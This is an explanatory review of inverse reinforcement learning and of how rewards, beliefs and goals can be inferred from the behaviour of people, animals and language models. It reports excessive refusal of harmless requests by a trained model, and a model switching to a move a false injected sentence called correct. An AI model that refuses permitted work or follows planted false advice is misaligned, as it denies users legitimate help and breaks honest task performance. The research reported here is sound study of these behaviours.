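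An agent that maximises nothing can still pass the test, and the guarantee does not cover this mistake, which is more likely when the assumed errors are larger. Krishnamurthy therefore also describes how an observer who can experiment could choose prices that make false passes less likely. The main application is a drone that manoeuvres in front of an enemy radar to find out whether the radar is optimising anything. The radar can make its utility harder to identify by responding slightly less well than it could, so that its responses only just satisfy Afriat's inequalities.

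In these tests the noise is in the observer's records. A related test covers agents whose choices are noisy because attention is costly, as in Matějka and McKay's model. In each of several environments with different rewards, the observer knows the true state on each occasion and how often the agent takes each action in each state. The attention cost function must be the same in every environment, but the observer doesn't need to know it.

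The data must then satisfy two conditions. First, given what the agent's choice reveals about its information, no other action would have been better on average than the one it took. Second, the agent could not have gained by swapping the ways it gathers information between environments. Krishnamurthy presents a theorem by Caplin and Dean that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for the data to come from an agent of this kind.

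Suppose an agent chooses between two crossings at a junction, and each is equally likely to be the better one on any morning. In one season the better crossing gives 1 more unit of reward than the other, and the agent finds it 73.1% of the time. In another season the difference is 3 units, and the agent finds the better crossing only 65% of the time. Adding one morning from each season, the agent's expected gain over always taking the worse crossing is 0.731 + 3 × 0.65 = 2.68. If it had swapped its ways of gathering information between the seasons, its total cost of attention would have been the same and its gain would have been 0.65 + 3 × 0.731 = 2.84. No fixed cost of attention can therefore explain its behaviour in both seasons, although one could explain either season alone.

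The example works because the observer knows the payoffs. If both the payoffs and the cost of attention are unknown, a constant reward with free information satisfies both conditions for any data. Krishnamurthy suggests requiring the inequalities to hold by some minimum margin, which excludes the constant reward. With data from only one environment, the second condition never excludes anything.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

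An observer can also test a model by fitting it in some environments and predicting behaviour in another before looking at the log, so that they can't adjust the reward afterwards. After the swap, for example, a copy of the old policy predicts a bridge share of 73.1%, and a reward for reaching X predicts 26.9%. If the two are equally likely at first, 14 ferry trips and 6 bridge trips make the odds e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1, in favour of the reward.

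*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this type on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to navigate grids with walls to reach a goal square. The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and in one test swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how closely the model followed the best route. A policy tied to particular squares or directions would have done much worse on the altered grids, so the result supports the view that the model was heading for the goal. However, the instructions named the goal, so the researchers did not have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

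The model also collected useless keys, which a reward for reaching the goal doesn't explain. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of attempts. An observer could assign a small reward to the key, or suppose that the model expected it to be useful, since keys usually are. These explanations would predict different behaviour if the instructions said plainly that the key did nothing.

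Failure is harder to interpret than success. The model chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the lack of a goal. They also cite Bellot and colleagues, who proved that there are limits to what an observer can infer about an agent's goals when the agent's picture of the world is inaccurate or when it enters unfamiliar surroundings.

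### What erratic behaviour can refute

Suppose someone proposes payoffs of 2 for the bridge and 1 for the alternative, with a softmax at β = 1, and the agent then takes the bridge on 650 of 1,000 mornings. The proposal predicts 731 bridge trips with a standard deviation of 14, so the observed count is almost six standard deviations too low. This refutes the combination of those payoffs with β = 1, but the same payoffs fit with β = 0.62. To rule out the payoffs alone, the observer would have to calibrate β separately.

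No record of behaviour could refute the claim that the agent is pursuing some reward in some way. Suppose the agent took the bridge on exactly the mornings when a coin landed heads. It could be indifferent between the towns, it could find following the coin rewarding, or it could strongly want to reach X but plan by coin toss. For the same reason, a good fit is evidence that the agent is pursuing a reward only if the fitted model could have failed.

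## Rewards inferred from real people, animals and language models

A researcher can compare a reward inferred from a simulated agent with the one in its program, but cannot look up the reward of a bus manager or a mouse. Studies of real agents therefore need another check, one stricter than a good fit to the choices used to estimate the reward, because a log-probability reward always fits those choices well.

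### Engines, routes and serves

In Rust's study of bus engines, Zurcher's decisions about replacing engines looked noisy because he knew facts that the records left out. The reward had two parts, the cost of a replacement and a running cost that depends on mileage. Both can be inferred from his decisions only relative to the size of the effects of those unrecorded facts.

A garage also keeps accounts, which could supply the missing scale. Suppose the estimates put a replacement at 10 units and the extra running cost of an old engine at 0.2 units a month. If a replacement costs $5,000, a unit is $500 and the old engine costs an extra $100 a month, which someone could compare with the repair bills. The comparison would be rough, because Zurcher may also have worried about stranded passengers, and repair bills don't include that concern.

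Rawat and Rust describe the largest application, a 2024 study by Barnes and colleagues that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters. The trips reflected how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the inferred reward improved global route quality by 16% to 24%.

That is good evidence that the reward is useful, but weaker evidence that it reflects people's reasons for their choices. Suppose drivers avoid a hilly road because it is badly lit. A penalty on hills would produce the same recommendations as a penalty on darkness until the council put up street lamps. A model with more than three parameters for every trip could easily make this kind of mistake, although each trip contains many separate choices of road.

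Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The state is the score within the game, and the action is the direction of the serve. From these, Anderson and colleagues infer how the server believes each direction affects the chance of winning. They also have to restrict the form of these beliefs, because otherwise many sets of beliefs would fit the data.

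We can do the same calculation at the junction. Suppose we know the payoffs are 2 in X and 1 in Y and that β = 1, and the agent takes the bridge on 62.2% of mornings. The log-odds are 0.5, half of what the payoffs imply. The agent behaves as if it thought the bridge led to X half the time and to Y otherwise.

Match records show how often each serve wins, so an observer can look for false beliefs in the server. However, any error in the assumed reward will look like a false belief. For example, a server who was saving energy for the next game would seem to misjudge the odds in this one.

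### Inferring a mistaken picture of the task

Usually the observer doesn't know the agent's reward function or its beliefs. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, tried to infer both from behaviour in a virtual-reality task from neuroscience. A "firefly" flashes briefly, and the player earns a reward by steering towards where it was and stopping close enough. The player has only a noisy sense of its own motion, so it acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over its own position and the target's. An MDP whose state the agent can't observe directly is called partially observable.

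The method assumes the player acts in its own best interest given its beliefs about the task, even if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose a player thinks each push on the joystick moves it 1 metre, but the actual distance is 0.8 metres. To reach a target 10 metres away, it makes ten pushes and stops 2 metres short. An observer who assumed the player's beliefs were accurate would conclude that it likes to stop early or finds moving tiring.

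Targets at other distances help distinguish these explanations. The false belief makes the player stop 1 metre short of a target 5 metres away and 4 metres short of one 20 metres away, whereas a preference for stopping 2 metres early would produce the same shortfall at every distance. A dislike of effort is harder to rule out because it could also produce a larger shortfall for distant targets. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring rewards and beliefs together has no unique answer in general, and that the observer has to restrict the possible models.

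Daptardar and colleagues train a policy in advance that takes a guess about the player's beliefs as an input and acts well for any guess within a chosen range. This avoids solving the player's problem afresh for every guess, which would take too long. They then adjust the guess to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Because the observer can't see what the player perceived, the method fills in the most probable perceptions.

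Daptardar and colleagues tested this on simulated players whose assumptions they knew, in one and two dimensions. They recovered those assumptions to within the error expected from limited data, and their estimates of the players' changing beliefs were close to the real ones. Because the simulated players came from the same family of models that the method searches, the test shows that the algorithm works but not whether animals behave like any member of that family. Daptardar and colleagues make the same point about real data and suggest adding other false assumptions to the family where necessary.

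The softmax describes perceptual errors poorly. It treats each error as independent, but a walker who misjudges the position of a door will keep veering the same way until they get a better look. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues allow for imprecise senses, imprecise muscles, and the randomness in choice that a soft-optimal agent shows. The observer sees only the resulting movement, not the muscle commands or what the person perceived.

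The walker's present position isn't enough to predict the next step, because past perceptions also influence later movements. The method therefore tracks the position together with a probability distribution over what the walker might currently believe. After each observed step, it updates this distribution and calculates how likely the step was.

A model like this can distinguish actions that gather information from actions the agent enjoys. Suppose the walker makes a detour through a lit area before heading for a dark doorway. They may like the light, or they may need it to see where they are. If they need it, someone with sharper senses should make a smaller detour. Straub and colleagues report that their method separates uncertain perception from the costs of behaviour in a light-dark task, provided the observer has suitable formulas for the movement, the beliefs and the costs.

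### Mice and their dopamine

A mouse exploring an arena has no set task, so there is no predefined reward to compare with the inferred one. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) instead compared the inferred reward with a signal from the mouse's brain.

Wu and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment by Markowitz and colleagues, who filmed freely moving mice and divided the recordings into short movements such as grooming and sniffing. The earlier team also measured the level of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals, in one part of the brain. They found that a simulated learner with dopamine as its reward reproduced the mice's sequences of movements. Wu and colleagues analysed 159 sequences, treating the present movement as one of ten states and the next as one of ten actions.

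Dopamine levels vary even when the same two movements occur in the same order. Wu and colleagues therefore infer a random reward, whose value for each state and action varies between occasions according to a distribution. Bayesian IRL also produces a distribution, but it describes the observer's uncertainty about a fixed reward.

The choices of an agent that cares only about averages reveal nothing about this variation, so the method needs an agent that cares about risk. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues assume that the agent judges a policy by the average of its worst 5% of outcomes. Suppose the reward at X is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the reward at Y is always 1. The average reward over the worst 5% of trips to X is 0.97. With β = 1, the agent takes the bridge on 49.2% of mornings.

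A constant payoff of 0.97 in X would produce the same log. The observer can't tell a low average payoff from a payoff with a high average that varies without seeing other choices or making assumptions, such as a prior over rewards and a fixed attitude to risk.

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on problems where they knew the true reward. In a 5 × 5 grid, a risk-averse agent could go to a reliable reward or to one that varied, and it chose the reliable one in nine of ten demonstrations. The method found both rewards and detected that one of them varied. Bayesian IRL estimated the averages reasonably well, apart from some false high values in one corner, but missed the variation. On a simulated running robot that risked a large random penalty at high speed, the method's estimated mean had a correlation of 0.92 with the true mean return.

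For the mice, the correlation between the average inferred reward and the average dopamine level was about 0.3. This was higher than for a model with fixed rewards, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation. The inferred distribution was also closer in shape to the dopamine data than the one from Bayesian IRL.

This check is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the behaviour, because the dopamine trace doesn't come from the behaviour. The check isn't fully independent, though. Wu and colleagues chose a lopsided bell curve for the rewards because earlier research had found that dopamine signals are lopsided. This curve has only one peak, but they report that the real distributions often had several.

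Potential shaping also complicates the comparison, because it changes the correlation with dopamine but not the mouse's behaviour. The figure of 0.3 therefore depends partly on which of the equivalent rewards the method happened to select. A reward-related signal is also not necessarily the reward itself. Wu and colleagues claim only to have found a reward that is compatible with the behaviour under their assumptions.

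### Goals that change

Animals also change what they want. For example, a commuter might strongly prefer X on weekdays, with a payoff gap of 3, and prefer Y equally strongly at weekends. With β = 1, the commuter chooses X 95.3% of the time on weekdays, 4.7% at weekends and 69.4% overall. An observer who assumed a single reward would estimate a gap of 0.82 in favour of X and conclude that the commuter was rather careless and had a mild preference.

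Letting the reward change every morning would be no better, since the observer could then explain each trip by a preference for that day's crossing. Some restriction has to link the rewards on different days. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, assume that an animal builds its behaviour from a fixed set of components called motifs. An animal grooming its side, for example, may combine a grooming motif with a turning motif. Only the weights on the motifs change, either from task to task or smoothly over time.

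The method learns the motifs from how states follow one another, then finds the weights that best explain the animal's choices under a softmax. It uses these weights to calculate the Q-values, then derives the rewards from the Q-values in the usual way.

Wang and colleagues checked the inferred rewards in a simulated grid with nine tasks, each rewarding movement towards a different place. The method recovered all nine reward maps from one shared set of motifs. They also applied it to mice in a maze, freely moving mice and monkeys that were drawing. The last step, from weights to rewards, is practical only when the states and actions can be listed. For continuous movement, the method describes how behaviour changes over time but does not infer the reward behind it.

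Predicting next weekend's trips at the junction could test whether goals differ at weekends. A model with one reward predicts that 69.4% of those trips will use the bridge, and a model with two predicts 4.7%, so even a few trips would distinguish the models.

### Recovering the reward used in training

Language models allow a stronger check of an inferred reward, because developers often have the reward used to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then learns to write responses that this network scores highly. Researchers can hide the scoring network from the observer and test how much of it the observer can reconstruct from the responses.

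Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, inferred rewards from two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. Then they looked for a reward that scored non-toxic responses above toxic ones by a clear margin. This approach has no β. It treats the trained model's responses as good examples and the original model's toxic responses as bad ones.

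On 500 test sentences, the recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. They did slightly better than the true reward, whereas an exact copy of it could only have tied. The test is flawed as a measure of recovery because it measures how well a reward detects toxicity, which two quite different rewards can both do well. The observer also knew what the training was about, having sorted the examples into toxic and non-toxic beforehand.

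In a smaller demonstration with sentences that ended in a kind or an insulting adjective, Joselowitz and colleagues directly compared the rankings given by the recovered and true rewards. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.40, so, ignoring ties, about 70% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the saved rewards classified text about equally well, but some mainly rewarded clean sentences while others mainly penalised toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because it might reflect differences in people's preferences. That seems doubtful, because all eight came from one fit to one model's behaviour.

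The researchers also retrained the models with the recovered rewards. The smaller model's chance of producing toxic text in response to a set of prompts fell from 12.4% before this training to 6.7% with the true reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. The larger model's chance fell from 23.7% to 22.2% with the true reward and 22.3% with the recovered one. These two results are close, but even the true reward hardly changed the larger model.

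Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, ran a more direct test on larger models. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy under such a penalty is

π_trained(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) × exp(β × R(x, y))

This is a softmax that starts from the old model's habits instead of from equal probabilities. A small β means a heavy penalty, so the trained model stays close to the old one. Taking logarithms gives

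β × R(x, y) = log [π_trained(y | x) / π_start(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Suppose training raises the probability of response A from 5% to 20% and leaves response B at 10%. The ratios of final to starting probability are 4 and 1, so β times the reward gap is log 4 = 1.39. An observer who ignored the starting model and applied an ordinary softmax to the final 20% and 10% would get log 2 = 0.69. The difference matters because a language model has strong habits of grammar and style before any reward training.

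Beigi and colleagues estimate the ratios without calculating any probabilities. They give a scoring network one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, and train it to identify the trained model's response. With just one response from each model, A and B, the odds that A came from the trained model are (0.20 × 0.10) to (0.10 × 0.05), or 4 to 1. The best scores for A and B therefore differ by log 4, the same gap as before. The constant for each prompt stays unknown, like the free number for each state in an MDP.

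They tried this with five known reward models, using Llama-2-7B as the starting model. The Spearman rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. The two rewards agreed on which of two responses was better in 84% to 88% of cases, and 89% to 93% of the responses in one reward's top tenth were also in the other's. The recovered reward was less accurate when the observer had fewer responses, with the correlation falling from 0.89 for 50,000 pairs to 0.79 for 5,000.

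Beigi and colleagues then trained the starting model again with the recovered reward. In one comparison, the average true reward of the responses was 2.15 for the starting model, 4.55 for the original trained model and 4.41 for the retrained model, so retraining achieved 94% of the original improvement. Another method, which trained the model to prefer the original trained model's responses without inferring a separate reward, reached 4.52. Again, someone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour doesn't need to infer the reward.

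A separate reward is useful for finding out what went wrong in training. Beigi and colleagues broke the recovered reward into thousands of simple features and looked for ones that were unusually active in known bad responses. They found 22 features connected with needlessly long answers, such as restatements and padding, and 19 connected with excessive caution. When they penalised the features connected with caution and trained the model further, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This suggests that the inferred reward is related to the model's behaviour. But the method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of a fault, so it can't find faults that nobody has noticed.

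### When no true reward is on file

Some studies examine how a model balances several values when nobody has set official weights for them. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that psychologists developed to study politeness. In the task, someone has baked a cake, and a speaker privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" and "not amazing".

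Murthy and colleagues assume that a language model chooses by a softmax over a weighted sum of three utilities: conveying the true opinion, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about honesty and kindness in a particular proportion. They estimate the weights, this proportion and β from the model's choices. The average β was between 3.5 and 6.2 for commercial models from three companies, so the models' choices followed the fitted utilities fairly closely.

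The estimated weight on appearing informative was higher for language models that reasoned before answering than for similar models that didn't. The estimated weights gave a mean squared error of 0.03 on choices that Murthy and colleagues had left out of the fitting, compared with 0.06 for random weights. This is a weak test because random weights are easy to beat.

Changing the instructions is a better test of the estimates. When Murthy and colleagues prompted models to be informative, the estimates shifted towards information, and when they prompted models to make people feel good, the estimates shifted towards kindness. The shifts were larger than those in people given the same instructions. This shows that the estimates respond to instructions as they should, but Murthy and colleagues fitted new weights after each change instead of using the old weights to predict the new behaviour.

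Murthy and colleagues also followed eight versions of two open models through training. As one would expect, the models put more weight on information when the training data emphasised truthfulness and following instructions than when it emphasised harmlessness. The starting model still seemed to matter more than the data. The three utilities came from research on people, and they note that another set of values might describe language models better.

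In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the beliefs and values of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that Arghal and colleagues had tested for goal-directedness. They recorded 3,194 decisions in a task where the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. They estimated its beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activity, and how much it valued each state by fitting a softmax with β = 1 to its moves.

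With both estimates, they could ask whether a bad move came from a mistaken belief or from a failure to act on a correct one. Suppose an agent at the junction gets a reward of 2 in X and 1 in Y, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the bridge leads to X and the ferry to Y, and a 40% chance of the reverse. It expects 1.6 from the bridge and 1.4 from the ferry. If it takes the ferry, it loses 0.2 by its own estimate, which Okcu and colleagues call the belief-action gap. Knowing the truth would add a further 0.4, because the agent could then always get 2. The two add up to 0.6, the agent's expected loss compared with always taking the better crossing.

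The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though its internal activity then indicated its location less precisely. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

This conclusion depends on the estimated values, which weren't very accurate. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves in the held-out data before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the model's apparent failures to act on its values may be errors in estimating those values. Okcu and colleagues describe the result as an inferred preference structure, not the model's true value function.

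### Comparing the checks

| Application | Assumed source of inconsistency | Check on the inferred reward or beliefs | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus engines | Facts missing from the records | Fit to the same decisions | Other rewards fit equally well |
| Google Maps | Not stated by Rawat and Rust | Quality of recommended routes | Wrong reasons can give good routes |
| Virtual fireflies (Daptardar and colleagues) | False beliefs and noisy senses | Known assumptions of simulated players | Players matched the model by design |
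| Freely moving mice (Wu and colleagues) | Random rewards and aversion to risk | Dopamine | Unclear how dopamine relates to reward |
| Training rewards (Beigi and colleagues) | Softmax around a starting model | Known reward, retraining and removal of faults | Covers only the kinds of text tested |
| Politeness (Murthy and colleagues) | Softmax | Held-out choices and changed instructions | Easy comparison; weights refitted each time |

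Inferred rewards are easiest to check when the true reward is known, but a simulation is too easy a test if the agent errs exactly as the observer assumes. The language models that Beigi and colleagues studied are a harder test, because ordinary training doesn't produce a perfect softmax. The dopamine comparison is the only one here that uses measurements from inside a living animal, and its correlation is too low to explain most of the reward.

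None of the human or animal studies made a prediction and then tested it with a change equivalent to swapping the bridge and the ferry. Among the language-model studies, the one that removed unwanted refusals comes closest, since it used the recovered reward to choose a change and then measured the result.

### Why a recovered reward need not be a goal

Even a perfect reconstruction of the training reward wouldn't show that the language model is trying to obtain it. The reward is part of the developer's software, and the model may never encounter it after deployment. Training makes some responses more likely and others less likely. A reward inferred from text summarises those changes without showing what produces them inside the model.

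A model pursues a goal in a stronger sense if it finds new ways to reach that goal when circumstances change. Suppose one model has learned to avoid a list of insulting words, and another has learned to avoid hurting people. On ordinary prompts they may write the same text, so an observer would infer the same reward from both. Their responses would differ if someone asked for a cruel remark made entirely of polite words.

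Retraining can't show which of the two an observer is dealing with, because a new model trained on the recovered reward may acquire the same habit. The weights that Murthy and colleagues estimated describe the model together with its prompt, since one sentence of instructions can change them.

Okcu and colleagues provide more evidence that a fitted value may not be a stable goal. They took the prompt from one decision and added part of the model's reasoning from another, where it had chosen a different move. The model then gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the actual prompt only 0.13 to 0.17, even though the grid and target square were still those of the original prompt. Values fitted to the model's usual behaviour would have predicted the original move.

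Another test added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice whenever the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move only 9.6% of the time. The model may still have been aiming for the goal and followed the false advice to get there. To find out, an experimenter could show it the result of the bad move and see whether it corrects its course.
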